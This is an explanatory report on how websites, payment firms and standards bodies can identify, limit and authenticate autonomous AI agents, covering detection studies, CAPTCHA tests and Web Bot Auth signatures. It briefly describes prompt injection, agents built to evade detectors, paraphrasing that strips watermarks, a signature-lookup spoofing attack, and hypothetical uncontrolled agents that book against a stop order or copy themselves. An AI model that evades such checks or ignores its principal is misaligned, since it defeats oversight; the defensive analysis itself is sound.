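# Identity, Account and Payment Checks as Controls on Autonomous AI Agents

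## Where can an autonomous agent be checked or stopped?

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions such as browsing, logging in or paying without a person approving each step. It typically connects a language model, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to tools that let the model click, type and call other programs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agent products, reports that releases surged in late 2024 and 2025. People can now ask an agent to find a cheaper energy tariff, appeal a parking fine or buy a plane ticket.

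Most online services were designed for people, and they treat the person using an account as the person making the request. Now that software can sign in, read questions and press buttons, an airline, bank or council has to decide which agents to admit and what to let them do. It can try to recognise agents by their writing or by how they move through a page, or it can ask for proof of who is behind a request, such as a signature, an account, a payment card or an identity document.

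The share of web traffic that comes from bots (automated visitors of any kind) depends on what is counted. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of websites, put bots at 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*. Its chief executive had predicted in March that bots would not pass the halfway mark until the end of 2027. For one week in June, Cloudflare's data also showed a bot share of 35.2% across all requests, not only those for pages, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). A person's browser also fetches a page's images, scripts and fonts, while a crawler often fetches only the text, so people probably make up a larger share of the wider count. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) put the bot share at over 53% for 2025, based on traffic to the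 security firm's customers, whose sites attract bots. All three figures count requests, and people still account for most of the time spent online, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bots have now passed human traffic online*.

AI agents are a small share of web visitors so far. In *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, Packer (2026) counted 9.8 million visitors over thirty days to late November 2026 and classed 44% as bots and 0.2% as agents browsing for a person. These figures are rough because the sample came from a few dozen customers of Packer's own detection service and left out software that fetches pages without running their scripts. However, Packer has little reason to make agents look rare, since the service sells agent detection.

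According to HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), 8.8% of agent activity in 2025 took place on account pages, 5% on login pages and 2.3% at checkout. These figures come from the traffic of the bot-detection company's customers. Rijo (2026) reported in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* that DataDome, which also sells bot protection, found an eightfold rise in AI requests to login pages over six months. Of the 21,491 sites that DataDome tested, 65.3% stopped none of its ten test bots.

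### A flight for at most $400

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to book a flight from Chicago to Denver next Friday for at most $400. The traveller is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The company that runs the agent's software is its operator. The airline is the service that must decide whether to accept the booking.

When an engineer runs an agent at home, the principal and the operator are the same person. With most consumer products they are different parties, and an airline may know one but not the other. Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, the documentation for its list of recognised bots and agents, distinguishes "direct" bots, which only their operator can send out, from "intermediary" bots, which many different end users can use. An airline may trust the firm that runs an intermediary agent but have no reason to trust every customer who gives it orders, a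 problem Cloudflare calls transitive trust. The company is experimenting with forwarding information about the end user with the request, so that a site can apply its rules to the party ultimately responsible.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation establishes what that party is allowed to do. If the agent logs in with the traveller's password, the airline has authenticated the account but doesn't know about the $400 limit, which is only in the message the traveller typed to the agent. Unless somebody passes the limit on in a form that the airline or the card company can read, neither will notice when a $390 fare and a $45 bag fee bring the booking to $435.

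The definition of authentication used by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assumes that a person is at the keyboard. According to the *Glossary* in NIST's digital identity guidelines, a claimant proves "possession and control" of an authenticator, such as a password, to show that they are the subscriber who holds the account. An agent with the traveller's password passes this test without being the subscriber. NIST has begun work on this problem. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project on how organisations can identify and authenticate agents, manage their permissions and link their actions to the person who delegated the task. The project would begin with agents inside a company, where the company can see both the agents and the systems they use. Its first phase leaves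 out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the kind the airline has to deal with.

### From the first request to the machine behind it

The traveller's agent passes several points at which someone could check it, and a different party holds the evidence at each.

The airline can check the agent's writing for signs that software produced it, but a flight booking contains little more than a name, some dates and perhaps a question to the support chat. A complaint letter or forum post would provide more evidence.

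The connection and the visit itself offer more. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, list four classes of signal by which a site can tell its visitors apart:

- the name that the software declares, a line of text called the User-Agent string, along with the headers that accompany it
- the network address and its reputation
- the technical fingerprint of the connection and the browser
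- behaviour over time

Anyone can copy the name in a request. HUMAN Security found that a significant portion of the requests bearing the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity crawlers did not come from those companies' infrastructure. The other signals are harder to fake, but detectors that rely on them miss some agents and wrongly flag some people.

A digital signature is stronger evidence. The operator generates two linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it publishes. For each request, its software uses the private key and the content of the request to compute a code called a signature. The airline then checks the signature against the request and the public key. The check succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed that content, so it fails if someone changes Denver to Dallas in a signed order on its way to the airline.

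NIST defines a signature as protecting authenticity and integrity and supporting non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot plausibly deny the signature later. A signature does not keep the content secret or prevent replay, in which someone records a valid request and sends it again. Protocols handle replay separately, for instance with a number that never repeats. A valid signature from the operator shows the airline that the operator's key signed the request. It is not evidence that the traveller wanted a flight or set a ceiling of $400. The signature is also valid if the agent is booking something else because it read a malicious web page with instructions planted in its text, an attack called prompt injection.

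Of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published a stable name and a range of IP addresses that sites could check, while six used browser names like Chrome's and home or local IP addresses. Signing has spread since, but *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, argues that sites still need a fallback for agents that do not sign.

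The next place to check an agent is the account. An agent that works inside the traveller's own browser or phone sends the airline the same cookies, account identity and device signals that the traveller would. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) advises them to treat a valid session as a sign that the visitor controls the account, but not to infer that a person did the clicking. The airline can still apply safeguards to the action, whoever is clicking: a spending cap, a new confirmation request sent to the traveller's phone, a receipt, and a way to undo the booking.

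When the agent pays, a bank or card company also sees the merchant and the amount. If the traveller has given the agent a single-use card number with a $400 limit, the $435 charge fails even if the agent has misread its instructions and the airline suspects nothing. A mandate, which is a signed record of what the traveller allowed, could also show the other parties the limit. Loosemore sees early payment schemes as a hint of how a mandate could work alongside a restricted card and a record of the purchase, but is unsure whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing, where a spending limit covers much less of what can go wrong.

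Last, an agent needs a computer to run on and a model, which may run on the same computer or be reached over a connection. The operator can build in a pause before risky steps. ChatGPT Agent asks for the user's approval before checkout, whereas Comet, the browser agent of the search company Perplexity, continues on its own once it has its instructions. Of the 30 products in the index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four that act autonomously did not. Almost all of the 30 depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could in principle cut off a large part of the market. They cannot cut off someone who runs a downloadable model on their own hardware, and when an agent uses one of their models to book a flight, they have no easy way to know whether the card is stolen.

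### Declared, undeclared, hostile and uncontrolled agents

What the airline wants to do with an agent depends on who, if anyone, stands behind it.

A declared agent tells the service that it is an agent and offers some proof of who runs it. The airline will usually want to serve it in order to sell a ticket, but may also want to limit its pace. Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes a queue that Cloudflare is building to slow legitimate agents without turning them away. If the booking goes wrong, the airline can trace it to the operator.

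At present, websites often refuse agents that declare themselves. Chen and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites with software that differed from an ordinary browser only in giving its name as ChatGPT-User, the name that OpenAI's page fetcher uses, and 21% of the sites refused it. The refusal rate was 0.5% when the software gave a Firefox name and 5.7% when it gave an unknown bot's name. Anthropic's real fetcher, connecting from an address that Anthropic publishes, received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the team's imitation of it. This suggests that many sites object more to a name they cannot verify than to the agent itself, but it is indirect evidence for signatures because the proof of identity in that test was a network address.

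An undeclared agent acting for a real customer appears to the service as that customer. An airline that refused the agent would lose money, and it may not be able to identify the agent. Lee and Elmore describe sessions that pass from human to agent and back, as when a shopper browses a store and leaves the checkout to an assistant. Limiting the action is the practical answer because it works without knowing who is clicking. Companies disagree about whether operators should have to declare their agents to services. Amazon has threatened legal action over the failure of Perplexity's Comet to identify itself as an agent. Perplexity, defending agents that fetch pages for a user from sites that ask bots to keep out, says that they "work just like a human assistant".

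A hostile agent is one that a person runs for fraud, abuse or attack, such as buying tickets on stolen cards to resell. The airline wants to refuse the agent and trace the person, but hostile agents can be very hard to recognise from their behaviour on the page. HUMAN Security observes that an agent that browses quickly and completes a checkout may be a shopping assistant or a fraud operation, since both behave the same way. Lee and Elmore note that a site that always returns the same block lets an attacker probe its defences and work out the rules. Cloudflare therefore plans to mix blocks, challenges and admissions at random for suspected bots. A fraudster can also use a well-known, properly signed agent, so a site that trusts the agent may end up trusting the fraudster too, a problem of transitive trust.

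An uncontrolled agent acts without, or against, the direction of any person. In a mild case, the traveller cancels the trip and tells the agent to stop, but it books the flight anyway. In a grave case, a system has copied itself to rented computers and pays its own bills. The airline would want to refuse the booking and help trace where the agent runs, but no principal will answer a complaint, and an agent using a stolen password looks like the real customer. The evidence for such agents is thin. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, cites 698 credible incidents of scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden goals while avoiding oversight, from more than 183,000 chatbot transcripts that users shared between October 2025 and March 2026. The paper notes that these are anomalies in chatbot output, not evidence of AI operating autonomously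 in the wild. It hypothesizes that finding a rogue system would require monitoring its writing, the spending on its infrastructure and its deployment simultaneously. An airline handling one booking sees almost none of this, while cloud companies and payment firms see more.

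## Can an agent be recognised by what it writes or how it behaves?

When a request arrives without a signature, the airline can still examine its text and how the visitor connects and moves through the site. A text detector can show that a language model probably wrote a passage, but that is little evidence of who sent it. Behavioural detection comes closer to identifying the sender, because it tells software from people by how they type, scroll, move the pointer and connect. Several research teams reported almost perfect results with it in 2026, but they tested it in laboratories on a handful of agents that mostly did not try to avoid detection.

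### Detecting AI-written text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing one that it calculates to be likely given the tokens before it. Statistical detectors run a finished passage through a language model and give it a high AI score if its tokens were mostly probable in this sense. Trained detectors learn to distinguish human from AI writing using large collections of both. Pangram, a commercial detector, cuts a text into segments, estimates the probability that AI wrote each one, and combines the estimates into a label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). Both kinds of detector need a cutoff score for flagging text. A lower cutoff catches more AI text but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of real people whom the detector wrongly flags.

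The best commercial detectors make few mistakes on unedited text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts, including paper abstracts, Wikipedia pages and Reddit posts, and on new texts from three recent models. Both tools labelled every text correctly, but 200 human texts are too few to establish a very low error rate. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in *n* trials rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3/*n*, which here is 1.5%.

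Detectors perform much worse when people and models work on the same text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested the same two tools on research abstracts. Neither flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015, before such models existed. When a model lightly edited human abstracts, in ways that academic guidelines allow, Pangram flagged 64–80% of them and GPTZero 38–49%. Software that rewrites AI text to sound human raised GPTZero's miss rate on the older set from 44.2% to 96%. An author who used AI to tidy the grammar was more likely to be flagged by GPTZero than someone who disguised a fully AI-generated abstract.

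Error rates also depend on what counts as "AI-written". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates for both tools when only the label "AI" counted. When the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" label and accepted its less confident verdicts, its false-positive rate rose about tenfold. The tools also disagree fairly often. Of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI in the newspaper study, GPTZero classed 108 as human.

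Studies of paraphrasing seem to conflict, partly because they measure different things. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors on human and AI texts that had been run through an automatic paraphraser. Paraphrasing raised the AUROC of five detectors, which is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen AI text above a randomly chosen human one. But at a fixed cutoff, all nine caught fewer AI texts. One detector, Binoculars, gained 0.081 in AUROC while its detection rate fell from 74% to 68%. A website has to act on a cutoff, so the fall in detection matters more to it than the better ranking. The most damaging changes in the study were simple edits to individual characters.

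*ARB* (2026) cites an experiment in which trained detectors lost 12 to 13 points of accuracy on ChatGPT answers that had been translated, summarised or paraphrased. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors* (2025), three tools that had been accurate on raw text from the Chinese model DeepSeek did notably worse on paraphrased versions. Errors also affect some writers more than others. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), several simple statistical detectors wrongly flagged more than 99% of academic texts by non-native writers as AI-written.

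### Watermarks in text

To watermark text, an AI company plants a signal in it while its model is writing, and a detector with a secret key can find the signal later. The best-known system is SynthID-Text from Google DeepMind, which Google uses in its Gemini models. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) explains that a model often has several plausible choices for the next token, and the system influences which one is chosen. It combines the secret key with the preceding tokens, usually four, to give each candidate a score that looks random to anyone without the key. High-scoring candidates are then chosen slightly more often. The detector recomputes the scores and checks whether the text has more high-scoring tokens than chance would produce.

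A simplified example shows why a watermark is easier to detect in longer text. Suppose each token counts as either "high" or "low", and the watermark raises the share of high tokens from about half, as in a person's text, to 60%. In a 20-token sentence, 12 high tokens are weak evidence of a watermark, because a person's sentence would have at least that many about one time in four. In a 1,000-token text, a person would almost never reach 600. *Watermarking* (2026) reports that longer and less predictable text carries more evidence, and that Google found no significant fall in user feedback when it tried SynthID-Text on about 20 million live Gemini responses.

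European law is making these marks common. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate synthetic text to mark it in a detectable way, according to United Nations University. Claude models launched in the EU since 2 August 2026 support marking from launch, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The company uses a version of SynthID-Text and applies it worldwide. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, as Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* reports.

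Rewriting can remove a watermark. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), an open-source toolkit's version of SynthID detected only 20% of its own watermarked texts and also flagged 5.4% of unmarked texts. Paraphrasing removed the watermark from 58 of the 59 texts it had detected. The same paper cites another team's milder result, in which the detection rate fell to 49.8% after paraphrase and 23.2% after translation. Google's own version may do better than the toolkit's, but neither result would justify a website treating a missing watermark as evidence of a human author. Watermarks attached to the meaning of whole sentences survive rewording better, but the attack in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) often defeated these too by restructuring the sentences.

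The airline's more basic problem is that text entered in a booking form cannot carry a watermark, since there is only one sensible way to write "Denver". *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, notes that this is true of any text with little room for variation, such as a factual answer or computer code. The survey adds that attackers can forge watermarks in human-written text and that AI companies share no common standard, so the airline would need a separate detector for each company's models.

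### Written by AI, sent by a person

Even a perfect text detector would be a poor detector of agents, because people often send AI-written text. The studies of admissions essays and newspapers both found widespread AI use, but people submitted those essays and published those articles. Claude's watermark may also appear in a letter that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

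A traveller can write a complaint about a lost suitcase and tell an agent to submit it through the airline's website. A text detector would correctly report a human author, although no person used the site. If the traveller instead asks a chatbot to rewrite the complaint and pastes the result into the form by hand, the detector would report AI writing, although no agent was involved. Text detection has some use against a flood of near-identical reviews or support messages, but the airline can often spot those by their number and similarity.

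### How connections and browsers differ

A website can collect behavioural evidence before the page loads. To open an encrypted connection, a browser sends an unencrypted message called the Client Hello, which lists the encryption methods and optional features it supports. Different software sends different lists in different orders. A tool called JA4 condenses the message into a short code, known as a connection fingerprint. A simple script that identifies itself as Chrome can usually be detected this way, because its fingerprint doesn't match any that Chrome produces.

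An agent that drives a real copy of Chrome sends the same greeting as Chrome. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) found that agents running on a user's own computer often shared their most frequent connection code with human browsers. Agents in the cloud were easier to tell apart because each company runs many identical machines.

Once the page loads, a script on it can read dozens of details about the browser and computer, including screen size, installed fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Together they form a browser fingerprint. Fayolle and colleagues and *FP-Agent* both found that ChatGPT Agent, which runs in OpenAI's cloud, reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, a very unusual combination for a home computer. But these details describe the machine, so an agent in the traveller's own browser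 reports the traveller's screen and fonts.

*FP-Agent* therefore concentrates on what visitors do after they arrive. The researchers, at the University of California, Davis, built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a discussion forum. They ran each of seven agents on it 1,000 times, and asked 56 undergraduates to perform each of the three tasks three times on their own computers. A script recorded 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features.

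The agents differed from the students in almost every movement:

- **Typing.** ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Atlas browser and Perplexity's Comet pasted whole passages into text fields. Claude's Chrome extension normally filled the fields by script. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys, but with average gaps between keystrokes of roughly 1 to 10 thousandths of a second. The students typed far more slowly and unevenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last.
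- **Scrolling.** Agents moved the page in sudden jumps, while students scrolled continuously and for more varied lengths of time.
- **Pointer.** An agent's pointer appeared at the button at the moment of the click. The students' pointers left a continuous, curved trail.

The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. They measured its performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. Using browser features alone, the classifier scored 0.82, losing points mainly because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same machine. It scored 0.9994 using behaviour alone and 1.0 using both. The combined version needed about a minute of activity in a visit to reach its best performance.

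The team then switched on Cloudflare's free bot controls and reran the tasks with all seven agents. The controls stopped only Manus, which is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it identifies itself. Comparing the controls with the researchers' classifier is somewhat unfair to Cloudflare, since the controls mainly target crawlers that collect pages and the classifier had already trained on these seven agents. Still, a small site that relies on the free controls has much the same protection as the test site did.

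### CAPTCHAs and other challenges

A site can also set visitors a challenge instead of watching them. The traditional one is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Early versions showed distorted letters, and later ones used pictures, sounds or small games. As software got better at solving them, companies moved to a single checkbox or no visible puzzle, with a script that examines the browser, cookies and pointer in the background. Attackers also pay CAPTCHA farms, where poorly paid workers solve the puzzles for bots. Proof-of-work challenges make the visitor's computer complete a calculation before the page opens. This adds up to a lot of computation for a crawler that fetches millions of pages, but very little for an agent that books a single flight.

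Fayolle and colleagues, most of them at the French research institute Inria, tested a range of these defences in January and February 2026. They set up nine test sites, seven with one kind of defence each and two with several, and sent six web agents to fill in a short form on each. They also sent simple scripts and older browser-automation tools, and visited the sites themselves. The table counts an agent as getting through if at least one of its configurations did.

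| Defence | What it does | Web agents that got through |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Asks bots to stay away | 6 of 6 |
| Name filter | Refuses software that gives a known bot's name | 6 of 6 |
| Google reCAPTCHA v3 | Scores the visitor without showing a puzzle | 5 of 6 |
| Prosopo | Shows a challenge that the visitor has to solve | 3 of 6 |
| Anubis | Demands a calculation (proof-of-work) | 6 of 6 |
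| Cloudflare Turnstile | Examines the browser and sometimes asks for a click | 5 of 6 |
| Cloudflare's free bot tools | Block known AI crawlers and challenge suspicious traffic | 6 of 6 |
| robots.txt, name filter, Prosopo and Anubis together | Combines four of the defences above | 3 of 6 |
| robots.txt, name filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare's tools together | Combines four of the defences above | 5 of 6 |

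Two agents passed all nine sites: OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, and Claude for Chrome running Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Opus 4.5, Claude for Chrome found the right spot on Prosopo's challenge but failed to click it. ChatGPT Agent solved that challenge and then got stuck in Turnstile, which never finished checking its browser. Some products offer a "stealth" mode meant to make an agent look human, but in this test it often backfired by creating combinations of browser details that no ordinary browser has.

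Prosopo's CAPTCHA still stopped half of the web agents and all the scripts and older automation tools, which may be enough for a site that only wants to keep out simple bots. But the agents that passed ran on models that now have successors, and a challenge that stops an agent because it misses a click is unlikely to stop it for long. Adding more challenges also makes the site more tiresome for human visitors.

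Sorting the same visits by fingerprint worked much better. A classifier using only the network address got 59.6% of visits right, and one using only the connection code got 45.4%. Browser details alone reached 93.1%, and all three sources together reached 99.3%, without any information about typing or pointer movements. So an agent could pass every defence and still be recognisable. However, the classifier had labelled examples of every agent, which a site does not have when a new agent appears. The human visits also came from only two Linux laptops. The local agents ran on the same laptops, so hardware alone cannot explain the differences between them and the people. But the test does not show how often the classifier would mistake real customers with old phones, unusual browsers or privacy tools for software.

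### A third class of visitor

Many bot detectors classify every visitor as either human or bot. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), from the Technical University of Munich and the firm Kontext, tested how such detectors classify AI agents. They trained four detectors on 5,000 sessions, taking the human sessions from a public collection of pointer movements by people solving CAPTCHAs and simulating the bot sessions. They then tested the detectors on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a popular program for automating browsers. Three detectors classified 39.1%, 34.5% and 30.0% of the agent sessions as human. The fourth classified none of them as human, which the researchers attributed to coincidental clues, such as the absence of scrolling.

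Detectors trained with a third class for agents no longer missed any agent sessions. This held for three types of model, each trained ten times on different samples of the data, and for increasingly sophisticated disguises, including replayed recordings of human pointer movements.

This is not very surprising, because only the three-class detectors were trained on examples of agents. The researchers acknowledge that a two-class detector trained to label agents as bots would have caught them too. The advantage of the third class is that a site can treat agents differently from other bots, for example by selling a ticket to a shopping agent and refusing a script that hoards seats.

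The detector got its perfect score by recognising the automation software, Playwright, rather than the AI using it. Playwright does not produce the constant stream of small movement signals that a physical mouse does. The detector could recognise every agent from how often the pointer sent a movement signal and how much the length of clicks varied. It did not need any of the features that the team had designed to capture an agent's rhythm of pausing, thinking and acting. An ordinary Playwright script should leave the same traces, but the test could not show whether the detector would label it as an agent, because the bots in the test were simulated. The researchers expect that an agent controlling the computer without such software would probably escape detection.

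The people in the comparison were also solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents were filling in forms, logging in and reading pages. To check that the detector was not just learning to tell these tasks apart, the team removed every feature linked to typing and scrolling, and the agent score stayed perfect. That addresses the most obvious objection, but different people recorded the two datasets in different ways, so the data could still differ in other respects.

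### From the laboratory to a live site

On a live site, a detector will encounter tasks, agents and versions that were not in its training data. *FP-Agent* tested the effect of unseen tasks by training on two of its tasks and testing on the third. The score for behaviour alone fell from 0.9994 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. With browser details added, it stayed above 0.93, partly because the same machines appeared in training and testing.

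Changing the software around the model can reduce a classifier's accuracy even more. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, showed that a website can often tell which of 14 language models is driving an agent from its actions and their timing, with F1 scores of up to 96%. When they put the same models into a different agent program, the classifier did little better than chance. Training on sessions from both programs restored most of its accuracy, to between 74% and 81%. The classifier usually did better than chance at spotting a model it had never seen, but for one model it did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks. A site owner would therefore need to collect new samples and retrain the classifier whenever a popular agent changes. Identifying models this way also puts users at risk, since a malicious site that knows which model is visiting can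 choose an attack that works on that model.

Agents are already changing. None of the seven agents in *FP-Agent* moved the pointer continuously between clicks. Later in the year, *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents did move the pointer from one click to the next, and pressed around 40 to 70 keys per session. The two studies did not test identical products, so the results are not a clean before-and-after comparison, but a rule that flags visitors without pointer movement would have missed all three agents in the later study.

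Kang and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, still reached 100% accuracy with a classifier that combined behavioural features with request timing and connection details. They ran six agents 30 times each through five small interaction puzzles and compared them with 30 people and three conventional crawlers. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had almost identical connection and request details, but they differed in their pace and in how they used the pointer and keyboard. After the first three requests of a visit, the classifier scored only a little over 60%, so a site that decided that early would often be wrong. The 30 people all used the same researcher's laptop, and the team did not test the classifier on later versions of the agents.

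Almost all of this evidence concerns agents that were not trying hard to hide. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026), agents that researchers had built to hide got into 89% of the pages in a test set. Existing detectors accepted their behaviour as human, although the timing between their actions remained a possible clue. A fraudster has a strong motive to hide an agent this way and the traveller's shopping assistant has almost none, so behavioural detection tends to work best on the agents that pose the least risk to an airline.

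The airline can use a fingerprint to detect that a visitor is using Comet or Skyvern, but not to determine who gave the instructions, whether that person owns the account or whether they approved the purchase. For that it needs some form of proof, such as a signed request.

### One million sessions

Suppose a detector works as well on a live site as these studies suggest, catching 99% of agents and wrongly flagging 1% of people. The 1% is a reasonable assumption, since one of the three-class detectors in the Munich study misclassified about 1.5% of human sessions, though as bots rather than agents.

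If an airline receives one million sessions and 1% come from agents, a detector that correctly classifies 99% of both agent and human sessions will catch 9,900 of the 10,000 agent sessions. It will also flag 9,900 of the 990,000 human sessions, so half of the sessions it flags will come from human customers.

The result depends heavily on the share of agents among the visitors. If *a* is that share, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

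*d* × *a* / (*d* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)).

With *d* at 99% and *f* at 1%, one million sessions give these results:

| Share of sessions from agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,980 | 9,980 | 17% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 10% | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 50% | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

The first row matches Packer's estimate that agents browsing for a person made up 0.2% of visitors in late 2026. At that share, five out of six flags fall on people. *FP-Agent* cites Cloudflare's figure that AI bots made 8.7% of requests for web pages in 2025. A site owner who used that share would conclude that nine in ten flags are correct, but it is the wrong share because it counts requests rather than visits and includes the crawlers that gather text for AI companies.

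The detector flags nearly 10,000 people in each of the first two rows, but the number of agents it catches differs. When agents are more common, the airline catches more of them for each person it bothers, so a detector that isn't worth using on its home page could be worth using on a page that attracts a higher share of agents.

A better detection rate barely helps. If 1% of a million users are agents, raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% catches 100 more agents, while halving a 1% false-positive rate spares 4,950 people. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.11%, or one person in 900. At Packer's figure of 0.2% agents, it would have to be about one in 4,500. By the rule of thumb for zero errors, a test would have to include some 2,700 people and wrongly flag none of them to support a rate of one in 900, and about 13,600 to support one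 in 4,500. *FP-Agent* had 56 human participants, and Kang and colleagues had 30.

A second check can remove most of the false flags if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Another test with the same error rates, applied to the 19,800 visitors flagged in the 1% case, would flag 9,801 agents and only 99 people. In practice the errors overlap, because an unusual browser or way of typing that triggers one detector is likely to trigger another. A CAPTCHA is a more independent second check and would clear most of the people, but it would also clear any agent that can solve it, as three of the six in the Inria-led test could.

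## How can an agent prove who operates it?

An operator that wants websites to admit its agent can identify the agent openly. The main scheme is Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare introduced in 2025. The operator's software signs the agent's requests, and the website checks the signatures. Operators could already identify themselves by name and network address, but anyone can copy the name, and many operators share an address with unrelated users.

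### Names and network addresses

Even an honest agent may have a reason to give a misleading name in its User-Agent string. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the draft standard for Web Bot Auth, describes an agent built on Chrome's software that needs to look like Chrome so that pages display properly, but also needs websites to be able to tell it apart. In August 2025, the software developer Willison examined a request from ChatGPT's agent and found that its User-Agent string named an ordinary Chrome browser.

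A network address is harder to fake, because the website sends its reply to that address, so an impostor would never receive it. But most small operators rent their addresses from cloud companies, which rent the same addresses to other customers, sometimes at the same time. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) explains that an operator that changes its address loses the reputation it had built up, and that a site that blocks an address also blocks everyone else who uses it. An operator could instead agree on a secret password with each website, but it can't do this with every site, and any site that holds the password could leak it.

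### A signed request, field by field

Web Bot Auth uses HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing web requests that was published in February 2024. The operator publishes its public key in a key directory, a short file at a fixed location on its website. The site that receives a request fetches this file over an encrypted connection, which confirms that the file comes from the operator's domain. Meunier and Major treat the directory's address as the operator's identity, so the operator can replace a key and keep its reputation.

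Before sending a request, the agent's software puts together a short text from chosen parts of it and signs that text with the private key. It then adds three headers to the request: one with the address of the directory, one listing what it signed, and one containing the signature. The request that Willison captured had these fields:

| Field | Value in ChatGPT's request | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
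| Signature-Agent | chatgpt.com | Someone passing the request off as another operator's |
| List of signed parts | The site's domain, the method (fetching or submitting), the path of the page, and Signature-Agent | Someone reusing the signature at another site, on another page or for another kind of request |
| created and expires | 20:53:58 and 21:53:58 UTC on 4 August 2025 | Someone using an old copy after the hour is up |
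| nonce (a one-time number) | A long random value beginning "_8jbGwfL" | Someone using the same signature twice, if the site remembers the number |
| keyid | A code computed from the public key, beginning "otMqcjr1" | An operator labelling its own key as someone else's |
| tag | web-bot-auth | Someone presenting a signature made for a different purpose |
| Signature | The code itself | Someone altering any of the signed parts |

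*Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, lists the checks Cloudflare makes on shopping agents registered with Visa and Mastercard, whose payment schemes build on Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare uses the key's ID to find the public key in its own store or in the directory. It confirms that the current time falls within the signature's validity window, that it has not seen the one-time number recently and that the tag is valid. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request as it arrived and checks the signature with the public key.

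The rebuilt text has to match the signed text exactly. The ticket seller SeatGeek, which wrote its own software to check ChatGPT's signatures, warns that including a page's search terms in its path makes a genuine signature fail. The public key that SeatGeek fetched from OpenAI's directory has the same code as the key in Willison's request.

A site must also look up each key together with the operator that published it. An attacker could publish a key in its own directory, wait until a site has stored it, and then send a request that names chatgpt.com but is signed with the attacker's key. If the site searched its stored keys by code alone, it would attribute the request to OpenAI. Meunier and Major point out that OpenAI could not detect this, because the site would never consult OpenAI's directory.

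### What the signature covers

The draft standard requires an operator to sign much less than ChatGPT's agent did. The operator must sign the site's domain and the Signature-Agent value, with a start and end time, but can leave out the page and the method. Anyone who obtains a signature that omits both can use it for any request to that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare's guide for operators, *Web Bot Auth*, recommends a much shorter window and suggests that a minute is often enough.

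By default, a Web Bot Auth signature does not cover the body of a request, which is where a booking form usually puts the passenger's name and the flight. An operator can cover it by adding a digest, a short code computed from the body, and signing that. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no body. The signature on the traveller's booking would therefore expose a change from Denver to Dallas only if the operator had signed the digest.

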